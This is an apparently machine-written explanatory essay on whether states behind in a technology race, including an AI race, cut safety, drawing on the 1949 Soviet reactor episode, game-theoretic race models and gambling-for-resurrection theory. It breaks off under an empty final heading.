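# Does being behind in a technology race make states accept greater safety risk?

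## What it means to be behind and to accept more risk

A technology race is a contest between states to be the first to build something that would make the winner much more powerful. The atomic bomb set off one such race and the long-range missile another, and many people now describe work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in the same terms. If the technology is also dangerous, each state has to decide how much time and effort to spend on safety while a rival is trying to finish first. Scholars of war, economics and AI policy disagree about how the state that is behind will respond. Some expect it to skimp on safety to catch up, while others expect it to copy the leader, wait, or drop out.

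In AI the worry mostly concerns the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. That is a conjecture about how officials would reason, but officials in the early nuclear programmes did have to make such a choice.

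### A reactor failure in 1949

In January 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had one industrial reactor for making plutonium, near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals, at the site that became the Mayak plant. The reactor held about 150 tonnes of uranium, and the country did not have enough fresh uranium for a second load. According to Zhores Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, the aluminium tubes that held the uranium had corroded over about five months of running and begun to leak water into the surrounding graphite. The operators shut the reactor down on 20 January.

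The heads of the project had two ways to proceed. The careful way was to drop the uranium blocks out of the bottom of the reactor into a basin of water, as the design allowed, and send them gradually to a chemical plant that would extract whatever plutonium they contained. But this would leave some blocks too damaged to use again, and nobody could calculate whether the plutonium made so far was enough for even one bomb. The hasty way was to pull the blocks up through the top of the reactor into the hall where people worked, sort them by hand, and put the good ones back once new tubes arrived. The blocks were by then so radioactive that this would irradiate the workers.

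Lavrenti Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, chose the faster method together with two senior administrators and the scientific head, Igor Kurchatov. The work took 39 days. The plant's male staff and thousands of prisoners moved about 39,000 blocks, and Kurchatov, who helped sort them, took a damaging dose of radiation. Nobody knows how many of the prisoners fell ill or died. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. Medvedev relies in part on the memoirs of the reactor's chief engineer, Efim Slavsky, which were not published until the 1990s, but the outline of the decision is clear enough.

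We can't conclude from this story alone that being behind made the Soviet leadership reckless, because it doesn't show what the same men would have done with a comfortable lead.

### The basic terms

The *leader* in a race is the side ahead and the *laggard* is the side behind. ("Ruler" here means a head of government, to avoid confusion with the leader of the race.) The *capability gap* is how far the laggard trails in the ability to build the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a combination of computing power, research progress and national income. The gap does not determine who wins, since a laggard can be lucky. Governments also act on their own estimate of the gap, which may be wrong.

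The *safety-performance trade-off* means that time or effort spent on safety lowers the chance of finishing first. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) define a state's performance in the race as its capability minus its investment in safety. A laggard can therefore improve its position by learning more, which is slow, or by *cutting corners*, which means choosing a faster or stronger version of the technology with a higher chance of disaster. The trade-off applies only to precautions that slow a state down, and some do not. Tubes with an anti-corrosion coating, like those the Soviet engineers ordered after the failure, would have made the reactor both safer and more productive.

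*Enmity* measures how much worse it is for a side if its rival wins than if it wins itself. The scale comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). A side's own safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the enmity. A state with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while one with enmity 1 finds losing as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high because of hatred, but also, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, because the technology would give so much power to whoever gets it. Enmity also falls if a government comes to see disaster as far worse than defeat, even if it likes its rival no better than before. Roussel and colleagues base their case for a mutual pause on a shift of this kind, arguing that losing control of AI is coming to be seen as worse.

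A *shared disaster* is an accident that harms every side, whoever caused it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the influenza epidemic of 1977–78, whose virus probably came from a research laboratory. The radiation at Kyshtym, by contrast, hurt Soviet workers and prisoners but did the United States no harm. Some race models also confine the harm to the player who skipped the precautions, as *To regulate or not* (2019) does in its model of a race for AI supremacy. So the 1949 case is good evidence of what a trailing government would do to its own people, but weaker evidence of whether it would risk an accident that could also destroy the government itself.

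### Three claims that people run together

"Laggards are dangerous" can mean that, at a given moment, the laggard is more willing to take risks than the leader. Roussel and colleagues find that this holds in a region of their model they call Subversion. There, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a small opportunity to overtake.

The claim can also mean that the same state would take less risk if it caught up. Comparing two states cannot prove this, because laggards often differ from leaders in other ways. They may be poorer, for example, or care less about casualties. A government that sent prisoners into a reactor hall in 1949 might have done the same if it had been ahead. Theory does not give a general answer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) finds that catching up lowers the shared risk when the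 rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close. When the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not pursue the risky technology unless it catches up.

"Accepting more risk" can also mean that a laggard adds to the total danger. Whether it does depends on whose accidents count. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's safety matters, so a reckless laggard that loses the race harms nobody. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption because real programmes run risky tests along the way. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as overall safety depends more on the eventual loser. A careful laggard could also add to the danger if the leader hurried for fear of being caught.

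Radiation records from Mayak bear on whether catching up makes a state more careful. Azizova, Bannikova and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers*, report that the average worker's yearly dose from external gamma rays fell from 0.3 sieverts in 1951 to 0.05 by 1960 and about 0.008 after 1980. The Soviet Union closed much of the nuclear gap over those decades, so the falling doses are consistent with a state growing more careful as it catches up. The timing fits this explanation less well. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* reports that average doses stayed very high until 1953, four years after the first Soviet test, and that protection practices changed considerably over the life of the plant. The workers may have become safer because their managers felt less hurried or because they had learned more about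 radiation.

### Choosing less safety and lacking the skill for it

A state can run a dangerous programme because it prefers speed, or because it does not know how to run a safer one. Either may be true of a state that is behind, but only the preference for speed is a decision to accept risk. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, a statistical study of workers at the Soviet Mayak site, attributes their exposure to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials and reports that their external doses were substantially larger than those at Hanford, a comparable American site. If that is right, the Soviet programme was behind and less safe than the American one, but not because it had traded safety for speed.

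Kate Brown, a historian of the plant, instead emphasizes that managers cut corners on training, facilities, worker safety and radiation monitoring to save money while they rushed to end the American monopoly. Security officials kept workers from knowing what the materials could do to them, so some of their ignorance was the result of policy. The two accounts overlap more than they conflict. Slavsky recalled that the people around the reactor in 1949 knew nothing of the danger and that Kurchatov did.

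A workable test of whether a state chose to accept more risk is whether it had a safer option that it knew about and could carry out. By this test, the decision of January 1949 was a choice. The high doses of the following years were only partly chosen, and nobody can now cleanly separate that part from the rest. The distinction matters because a laggard that lacks skill may become safer if others share their methods with it, while one that has chosen speed may use the same methods to go faster. Stafford and colleagues find that this risk compensation can weaken or even reverse the benefit of safer technology when the rivals are not yet deploying its riskiest versions.

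### A worked example

Suppose a win is worth 1, a rival's win 0.2 and a disaster 0, so enmity is 0.8. Each state can be careful, which rules out disaster, or cut corners, which carries a 15% chance of disaster. (Roussel and colleagues assume the same 15% for a state that races, based on surveys of AI researchers.) The odds are invented and describe three separate decisions. In each, the rivals stay careful whatever the state does, so the odds do not together describe a single race.

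| State and choice | Disaster | Win | Rival wins | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near laggard, careful | 0% | 5% | 95% | 0.24 |
| Near laggard, cutting corners | 15% | 25% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Leader, careful | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0.76 |
| Leader, cutting corners | 15% | 72% | 13% | 0.746 |
| Distant laggard, careful | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Distant laggard, cutting corners | 15% | 1% | 84% | 0.178 |

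The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. For the near laggard, being careful has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. Cutting corners has an expected value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.37, and the 15% chance of disaster adds nothing because disaster is worth 0. The near laggard therefore cuts corners, while the leader and the distant laggard stay careful.

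All three states have the same preferences, but cutting corners improves their chances of winning by different amounts. A loss is worth 0.2 more than a disaster, so a 15% chance of disaster lowers any state's expected payoff by 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. A win is worth 0.8 more than a loss. Cutting corners adds 20 percentage points to the near laggard's chance of winning, which is worth 0.16, well above 0.03. It adds only two points for the leader (0.016) and one for the distant laggard (0.008), which is too little to justify the risk. But the leader would also cut corners if doing so added four points instead of two.

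Now lower the enmity to 0.2, so that a rival's win is worth 0.8. The near laggard gets 0.81 by being careful and 0.73 by cutting corners, and it stays careful. In general a state gambles when

extra chance of winning × enmity > chance of disaster × (1 − enmity).

With the odds in the table, the near laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.43, the leader at 0.88 and the distant laggard at 0.94. At an enmity of 1, the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement in the odds justifies any risk of disaster.

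The example also shows that one of the three claims can hold without the others. The near laggard takes a risk that the leader refuses. If it caught up and had the leader's odds, it would become careful, even if its enmity stayed the same. The example settles very little about total danger, because it leaves out how the leader would respond to a rival that has started taking risks.

### Three views of the laggard

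The view that states cut safety when they are behind treats a state just behind the leader as the typical case. In formal race models, whether that case is typical depends on the size of the gap and how bad losing would be.

Another school of thought focuses on the ruler who makes the decision. Defeat may do a country considerable harm, but its ruler may lose everything, including office, freedom or life. For such a ruler, a rival's win may be worth nothing, which puts the ruler's enmity at 1 even if the country's is far lower. The distant laggard's gamble then has a value of 0.01, compared with 0 for caution, so the ruler takes it. Political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*, which means taking a bet that is bad on average because only a lucky win can save the person betting.

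The third view holds that the table leaves out the two things trailing states mostly do, copying the leader and withdrawing. An *imitator*, a laggard that copies what the leader has already shown to work, still gains something when it comes second. If copying raises the value of a rival's win to the near laggard from 0.2 to 0.6, the laggard gets 0.62 by being careful and 0.61 by cutting corners, so it no longer has a reason to gamble. The Soviet programme was an imitator too. According to the encyclopedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project*, it gave priority to replicating Fat Man, the American plutonium bomb. The leadership that had the uranium blocks sorted by hand was hurrying to make plutonium for a design that the United States had already tested.

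## Race models in which the side behind cuts safety

In the worked example above, the rivals stayed careful whatever the state did, but real rivals respond to each other. Economists use game theory to study such situations, looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no side can do better by changing only its own. In several race models, the weaker side takes fewer precautions than the stronger one in equilibrium. These models make the best formal case that laggards skimp on safety, although in most of them the laggard's poor safety does not cause the disaster.

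### A race scored as capability minus safety

The simplest of these models comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who circulated it in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. For example, a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

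Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model and interpret µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When µ is large, teams usually differ in capability by more than any of them could gain by dropping every precaution, so a team rarely benefits from cutting safety. When µ is close to zero, the teams' levels of precaution determine who wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

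### When each side knows only its own strength

Suppose each side knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With n sides and an enmity of e, a side with capability x chooses a safety level of

x / (en − e + 1)

or 1, whichever is lower. For two sides at an enmity of 1, the bottom of the fraction is 2, so each side's safety is half its capability. A side with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety of 0.2, one with a capability of 1 chooses 0.5, and one with a capability of 2 or more takes every precaution.

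Weaker sides choose less safety because they have less to lose by cutting it. A small cut might move a side ahead of a rival with almost the same score, but if the side was going to win anyway, it now wins with a more dangerous technology. A weak side probably wasn't going to win anyway, so it rarely suffers this harm. With two sides, a small cut gives the weak and the strong the same chance of overtaking their rival, because capabilities are spread evenly. A weak side still doesn't cut safety to zero, because a win is worth less when it is less safe. Winning at safety s is worth s and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e) × s, so the gain from winning rather than losing is e × s, which shrinks with every cut.

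The weaker side clearly accepts more risk in this model, but in equilibrium it never cuts safety by enough to overtake a stronger one. At an enmity of 1, for example, a side with a capability of 0.4 scores 0.2 and a side with a capability of 1 scores 0.5. The most capable side always wins and only the winner's safety matters, so the weaker side's lower safety does not directly raise the chance of disaster. If µ is 1, safety averages one in six for the loser and one in three for the winner, which makes the chance of disaster two in three.

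Low safety therefore leads to disaster only when every side is weak. If µ is 4, each of the two sides has a 50% chance of being weak enough to cut safety at all. Both are that weak 25% of the time, and the overall chance of disaster is about 8%. Adding a competitor can make the race safer because it makes a weak winner less likely. At an enmity of 0.5, a third side lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%.

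The result depends on the strongest side being certain to win. Armstrong and colleagues assume that scores rise with capability because otherwise a side would gain by destroying some of its own capability. This argument is fair, but it doesn't rule out a race decided partly by luck.

### When everyone can see the gap

If each side knows exactly how capable the other is, the leader still always wins, but how safely it wins depends on what the laggard would be willing to do to overtake it.

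Suppose the capability gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the laggard can overtake it by going just below 0.3. Winning is then worth almost 0.3 to the laggard, because its technology would work almost 30% of the time. Losing is worth only 0.25, because the leader succeeds half the time and the laggard values the leader's success half as much as its own. The laggard would therefore overtake, so the leader has to choose a lower safety. If the leader chooses 0.4, the laggard has to go below 0.2 to win. Winning is then worth a little under 0.2 and losing is worth exactly 0.2, so the laggard has no reason to try. The leader chooses 0.4 because it is the highest safety at which the laggard gains nothing by overtaking.

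In general, the laggard has to choose a safety below the leader's safety minus the gap. It is indifferent between winning and losing when

leader's safety − gap = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety,

which gives a leader's safety of gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues work out the laggard's side of this equilibrium as well. The laggard's safety is (1 − enmity) times the leader's, or 0.2 in the example.

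| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |

In this model, the laggard is always less safe than the leader, and the ratio of their safety levels depends only on enmity. The laggard always loses, so its own safety level never causes a disaster, but it does harm because the leader cuts safety for fear of losing to it. The leader would take every precaution if it had no rival, but with a rival 0.2 behind and an enmity of 0.5, it wins with a technology that fails 60% of the time.

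The first three rows also show that catching up makes a laggard less careful. When it narrows the gap from 0.4 to 0.1, both it and the leader become less safe. The laggard becomes safer only if it overtakes the leader and builds a lead of its own. At a gap of zero, both sides drop every precaution and disaster is certain, although neither is behind.

Armstrong and colleagues find that risk can rise when the sides know each other's capabilities. For two sides with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 4, the risk is about 8% if each side knows only its own capability and 23% if both capabilities are public. The risk is high under secrecy only when both sides are weak, but with public capabilities it is high whenever the two are close, which happens more often.

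Bova and colleagues show how a policy called the Windfall Clause could weaken the laggard's threat without slowing anyone down. Under the clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives up half the prize, and the companies value the donated money as highly as their own profits, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.25. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety then doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, because the laggard has less to gain by overtaking. However, the promise has to be believable, and a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to break it.

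### Later models of a leader under pressure

Two models from 2026 extend this line of work, and neither of them needs a reckless laggard to produce a dangerous race.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop a technology at any time. Research outside the firms steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. Once the more capable firm passes that level, both firms face a risk of disaster, which grows the further that firm goes beyond it. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader may stop and wait, but the firm behind still always develops at full speed. Developing faster raises its profits at no cost, and adds no danger because only the more capable firm's technology can cause the disaster. The firm behind also has a tactical reason to keep going,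 because slowing down would make waiting less attractive to the leader.

The leader's choice depends on what it expects to happen once the follower catches up. In one numerical example, if the follower will keep racing whatever happens, the leader's future profits are 0.3448 if it races from the start and 0.3396 if it slows down until the follower draws level, so it races. If the leader expects the follower to slow down too once they are level, it prefers to slow down and let the follower catch up. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

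*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three identical companies, so none of the danger that racing adds comes from being behind. The companies compete to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption that Gan takes from a published scenario, so the size of the effect is illustrative. Gan attributes the difference between the race and the rule to two causes: the companies want to beat each other, and each bears only part of the risk it creates. Competition for the prize accounts for over 90% of the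 difference if one removes it first, and 65% if one averages over both orders of removal.

### A laggard that can win by luck

In the models of Armstrong and Bova, a laggard's poor safety does no direct damage because the laggard can't win. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption. They keep the same scoring rule, which they call performance, but let chance play a part in who wins. State A beats state B with probability

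exp(m × A's performance) / [exp(m × A's performance) + exp(m × B's performance)]

where exp is the exponential function and m is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how surely a small lead in performance wins it. At an m of 0, the race is a coin toss. With a performance lead of 0.2, the state ahead wins 55% of the time at an m of 1, 73% at 5 and 88% at 10. As m grows without limit, the best performer always wins and the model becomes the earlier one.

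Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with early work on the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much a country would improve its chances by putting in more effort. Decisiveness is higher when the new technology is a variation on one that already exists.

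The side behind still cuts safety when the model includes luck. When each state knows only its own capability, more capable states choose more safety and also perform better. A stronger state can give up some of its advantage to be safer and still expect to win more often than a weaker one. But the weaker, less safe state now sometimes wins, and its lack of precautions can then cause the disaster directly.

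When luck matters more, a laggard is more likely to win, but it also gains less from cutting safety because a small improvement in performance has less effect on the odds. In the model with private information, the second effect always outweighs the first, so risk rises as the race becomes more decisive and luck matters less. When capabilities are public, risk is also higher in an extremely decisive race than in one close to a coin toss.

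Luck also affects whether making capabilities public makes a race safer. In a race that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, making capabilities public increases the risk if m is above about 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. Below that, it reduces the risk, because states that find themselves far apart compete less, and the leader and a close rival both raise their safety quickly as luck matters more. A government that wanted to reassure a laggard by being open about its own programme would therefore need to know how decisive the race was, which is hard to measure.

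### When the loser's accidents also count

Even when luck plays a part, the laggard's technology in these models can hurt people only if the laggard wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also account for the loser's risky tests by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety. The winner's weight ranges from 1, as in the basic model, down to one half.

In the earlier race with a gap of 0.2, the leader chose a safety level of 0.4 and the laggard chose 0.2. If both levels count equally, overall safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70%, even if neither state changes its behaviour.

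States choose less safety when the loser's programme also contributes to the danger. If half the danger comes from the rival's programme, a state that makes its own programme safer gets only part of the benefit but bears the whole loss in performance. The higher the enmity, the less the state values the benefit that goes to a winning rival. When no state knows how capable any state is and enmity is 0.9, giving the loser's programme as much weight as the winner's reduces each state's safety to 55% of what it would otherwise be, unless safety was already at its maximum. In simulations where capabilities are public, risk also rises steadily as the loser's weight increases.

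Of these results, this one gives the strongest reason to worry about states that are behind, because here a state can increase the danger without winning. The exception is that when each state knows only its own capability and enmity is below 1, very weak states become more careful. They will probably lose, and their own accidents could spoil a rival's success from which they would gain something. The riskiest states are then those of moderately high capability. The weakest states are the least safe in this version only if they regard a rival's win as about as bad as disaster.

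A state also takes fewer precautions when its rival worries less about disaster, whichever of them is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, and they find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. An autocracy that is behind may therefore frighten the leader both because it is close and because it worries less about disaster.

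All versions of this model assume that both states are already in the race with fixed budgets, so a laggard can choose how careful to be but not whether to take part. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons, and models that let a laggard drop out produce different results for the weakest states. Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare their results with past weapons programmes, but such cases can't show whether a state that pressed on was choosing between speed and safety or between racing and dropping out.

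### Taking a gamble on a different approach

The side that is behind can also take risks with its research strategy, by betting on an approach that might leap ahead or might fail. In Cabral and Anderson's (2004) *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, two players choose how much luck affects their relative position, but can't change how fast they advance on average. Patient players play it safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, finds conditions for a similar result in a race where each firm chooses between a safe technology and a risky one, and compares this behavior to the idea in sport that a losing team has nothing to lose.

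In these models, the side behind takes more risk because a player's payoff has a floor and a ceiling. Suppose that being three steps behind is worth 0.05, two steps behind 0.10 and one step behind 0.30, with the leader getting the rest of a total of 1. A player two steps behind can stay there or toss a coin to move one step up or down. The coin toss is worth 0.175 on average, against 0.10 for staying put, because a step up gains 0.20 and a step down loses only 0.05. The same coin toss lowers the leader's average payoff from 0.90 to 0.825. The leader therefore avoids the bet, even though it doesn't change anyone's average position.

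A laggard may want to avoid copying the leader for the same reason. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000), two firms each choose between two lines of research. If both choose the same line, both succeed or both fail, and the gap stays the same. If they choose different lines, one may succeed while the other fails. Suppose the better line succeeds 50% of the time and the other 48%. If the leader takes the better line and the laggard takes the worse one, the gap narrows 24% of the time, widens 26% of the time and otherwise stays the same. With the payoffs above, taking the worse line is worth about 0.135 to the laggard, compared with 0.10 for following the leader. The laggard accepts a slightly worse chance of success because following the leader would keep it two steps behind.

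The leader, on the other hand, wants to do whatever the laggard does. Cabral compares this to a race between two sailing boats, in which the leading boat copies the other's moves to protect its lead. Either firm would be at a disadvantage if it were predictable, so both choose at random, but the leader picks the better option more often than the laggard does. As a result, the leader tends to pull further ahead.

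Cabral proves this only for two players with fixed budgets who choose at the same time. The leader must also be far enough ahead, unless one makes extra assumptions about patience and payoffs, and the two lines of research must be almost equally promising. If the worse line in the example succeeded only 10% of the time, it would be worth 0.0875 to the laggard, less than the 0.10 from copying the leader. When one method clearly works and the other probably doesn't, both the laggard and the leader will choose the one that works.

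The side behind may accept a much worse bet when only the side ahead can win. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) models a race in which the loser gets nothing and the side behind cannot win until it catches up. The side behind takes a risky option however low its average return, until it falls so far behind that it drops out. The leader never takes a risky option with a lower average return than the safe one. If the risky option's return is somewhat higher, the leader may take it when its rival is close to giving up, to try to push the rival out.

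None of these four models includes the possibility of a disaster. In them, "risky" research is research whose effect on the race is uncertain, and it may be safe for everyone else. A new reactor design, for example, could fail by producing no power or by melting down, but only a meltdown would endanger others. To conclude from these models that laggards endanger others, one would have to assume that the approaches a laggard prefers are also more dangerous, and then check whether the laggard would still prefer them given that danger.

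In the example with the two lines of research, suppose the laggard's different approach carries some chance of disaster and copying the leader carries none. The laggard will accept up to a 26% chance of disaster if disaster is worth 0 to it, which is only slightly worse than being three steps behind, but only about 3% if disaster is worth −1. So a laggard with "nothing to lose" is one for which disaster is hardly worse than defeat, meaning that its enmity is close to 1.

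## Gambling for resurrection: rulers with little left to lose

Political scientists developed the idea of gambling for resurrection by studying wartime rulers who could not survive a defeat. Even for wars, the evidence is mixed, and technology races meet the theory's conditions less often than wars do.

### How judging rulers by results can prolong a war

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat the decision to fight as a principal-agent problem. The citizens (the principal) leave the decision to a ruler (the agent), who knows more than they do and may have different aims. Some rulers are too timid to fight when fighting would serve the country, and others are too eager. Citizens would like to reward good decisions and punish bad ones, but they don't have the information the ruler had. They therefore judge by the outcome of the war, keeping rulers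 who win and removing rulers who lose.

This rule gives an aggressive ruler a reason not to start a foolish war, because the war will probably end in defeat and removal from office. But a ruler can also make the best possible decision, have bad luck and lose office anyway, and the citizens then lose an effective ruler.

The rule does more harm once a war is going badly. Suppose the country would lose 10 by making peace now, while fighting on gives it a 20% chance of gaining 10 and an 80% chance of losing 30. Fighting on means an average loss of 22, so well-informed citizens would make peace. But a ruler who makes peace on losing terms will lose office, while one who fights on has a 20% chance of keeping it. The ruler therefore fights on, driven by the same threat of removal that discouraged starting a bad war.

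The ruler in this example benefits from *limited liability*, a cap on what a gambler can lose, which means that outcomes worse than the cap are no extra deterrent. The term comes from company law, under which shareholders can lose only what they invested. For example, a bank might owe its depositors 100 and have assets worth 90. If it closes today, its owners get nothing. If it can instead make a bet with a 20% chance of raising its assets to 150 and an 80% chance of cutting them to 40, the bet lowers the average value of the assets from 90 to 62. The owners still want it, because they keep 50 if it succeeds, while if it fails they are no worse off and the depositors bear the loss.

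Expected time in office can also cap a ruler's losses. *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) explains the idea that a ruler who expects to lose power soon can lose only the short time in office that peace would have brought. Suppose victory would bring ten more years in power and defeat would bring immediate removal. A ruler who otherwise expects one more year gains by fighting if the chance of victory is above 10%, while one who expects eight more years needs a chance above 80%.

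### When a worse defeat brings no worse punishment

A ruler who will lose office after a small defeat may still have reason to stop fighting, because a bigger defeat may bring a worse fate. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans 2000) distinguishes three fates: staying in power, losing power, and losing power with the further punishment of exile, prison or death. The likely fate depends on the type of regime. In mixed regimes, several groups compete for power but much of the population is excluded. Only the rulers of these regimes are likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed after a moderate defeat as well as a disastrous one.

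Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 1, losing it but staying free at 0.3, and losing it and being punished at 0. Fighting on has a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of total defeat followed by punishment, so its expected value is 0.2. A ruler who could make peace and retire gets 0.3 by settling, and so settles. A ruler who would go to prison even after a modest defeat gets 0 by settling, and so fights on, because total defeat would be no worse.

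In *War and Punishment*, a book from the same year, Goemans develops the argument with statistics and case studies of Germany, Britain, France and Russia in the First World War. Democracies tend to leave losing wars quickly to appease the public, and dictatorships do so to avoid being overthrown by enemies at home. Leaders of mixed regimes see little extra risk in fighting on and hoping their luck changes. So the theory doesn't imply that every autocrat will gamble, since a dictator with a firm hold on the country may have a lot to lose if the bet fails.

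Two later works support the point that a ruler's personal fate affects the willingness to compromise. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) find that rulers make more concessions when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when losing office is less dangerous. Their theory correctly predicts which non-democratic regimes become involved in wars. In a doctoral dissertation on civil wars between 1980 and 2010, Prorok finds that leaders who bore responsibility for the war were more likely than other leaders to be punished if it went badly. They were also less likely to end the war or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to have extreme outcomes.

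### A gamble with everyone fully informed

Downs and Rocke's explanation depends on citizens knowing less than their ruler. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that the gamble can occur even when everyone knows everything. In their model, a ruler needs the support of more than half of a group of n people, the *selectorate*, and cares only about staying in office. Each member backs the ruler with a probability s, which rises with the share of the disputed prize that the country obtains. The ruler's chance of staying in office is approximately

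Φ[√n × (s − ½)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a selectorate of 200, the ruler has an 8% chance of survival if s is 0.4, a 50% chance if it is 0.5 and a 92% chance if it is 0.6. Moving from 0.2 to 0.3 barely helps, since the ruler is almost certain to fall either way.

If a ruler's war is heading for an outcome that would put s at 0.4, the ruler has an 8% chance of survival. A risky new strategy that would lead to 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability keeps the average at 0.4 but raises that chance to 46%. For a ruler heading for 0.6, a strategy with equal chances of 0.4 and 0.8 would cut the chance of survival from 92% to 54%. The first ruler therefore wants risk and the second avoids it, although they have the same aims and the same kind of supporters.

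Goemans and Fey assume for simplicity that a gamble leaves the average outcome unchanged, but they argue that their results would extend to gambles that lower it. For example, under the formula, if the ruler at 0.4 could take a 30% chance of reaching 0.6 and a 70% chance of falling to 0.1, the average would drop to 0.25, but the ruler's chance of survival would still rise from 8% to about 28%.

The side that is ahead can sometimes prevent the gamble by offering the losing ruler better terms. Whether it does so depends on whose supporters care more about the outcome. If the losing ruler's supporters would accept a modest settlement, the winning ruler prefers to secure peace by offering one. If they demand more than the winner's supporters do, any offer they would accept would endanger the winning ruler, who then lets the loser gamble. Citizens on the losing side would do better if they could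 promise not to punish a ruler who started at a disadvantage. But nobody would believe them, because they would have no reason to keep the promise after a bad outcome.

### Germany's submarine decision in 1917

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, attacking merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. German politicians and generals had concluded that they could not hold out much longer. Submarines might force Britain to negotiate by starving it of shipping, but they would probably also bring the United States into the war.

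The German leadership understood this danger. Its ambassador in Washington had warned of it repeatedly, and Field Marshal Hindenburg wrote the day before the decision that the high command expected war with America. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan as an all-or-nothing bet that risked Germany's existence as a great power. When he asked what would happen to the country if the admirals were wrong, they countered that without the submarines it would be exhausted and begging for peace by autumn.

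According to Goemans and Fey, Germany's leadership needed a victory for domestic reasons. The Socialists had become the largest party in parliament, and the ruling elite refused to share power with the working class. It planned to reward the population for its sacrifices with conquered land and payments from the defeated, and it feared revolution if it won neither. British politicians could instead keep public support by extending the vote, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate. The British government knew about the submarine threat in December 1916 and still announced terms that it expected Germany to reject. This fits the model's case of a winning ruler who would rather face the loser's gamble than make the concessions a settlement would require.

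The case is good evidence that well-informed people can knowingly take a bet that may ruin them. It is less clear that the ruler's interest differed from the country's. Germany expected to lose without the submarines, and the peace Britain offered was harsh, so a patriotic chancellor who was sure of his job might have taken the same risk. Goemans and Fey reply that the elite feared losing its privileges at least as much as it feared military defeat. They chose the case for its importance and do not present it as a substitute for a test on many wars.

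### The same gamble made by mistake

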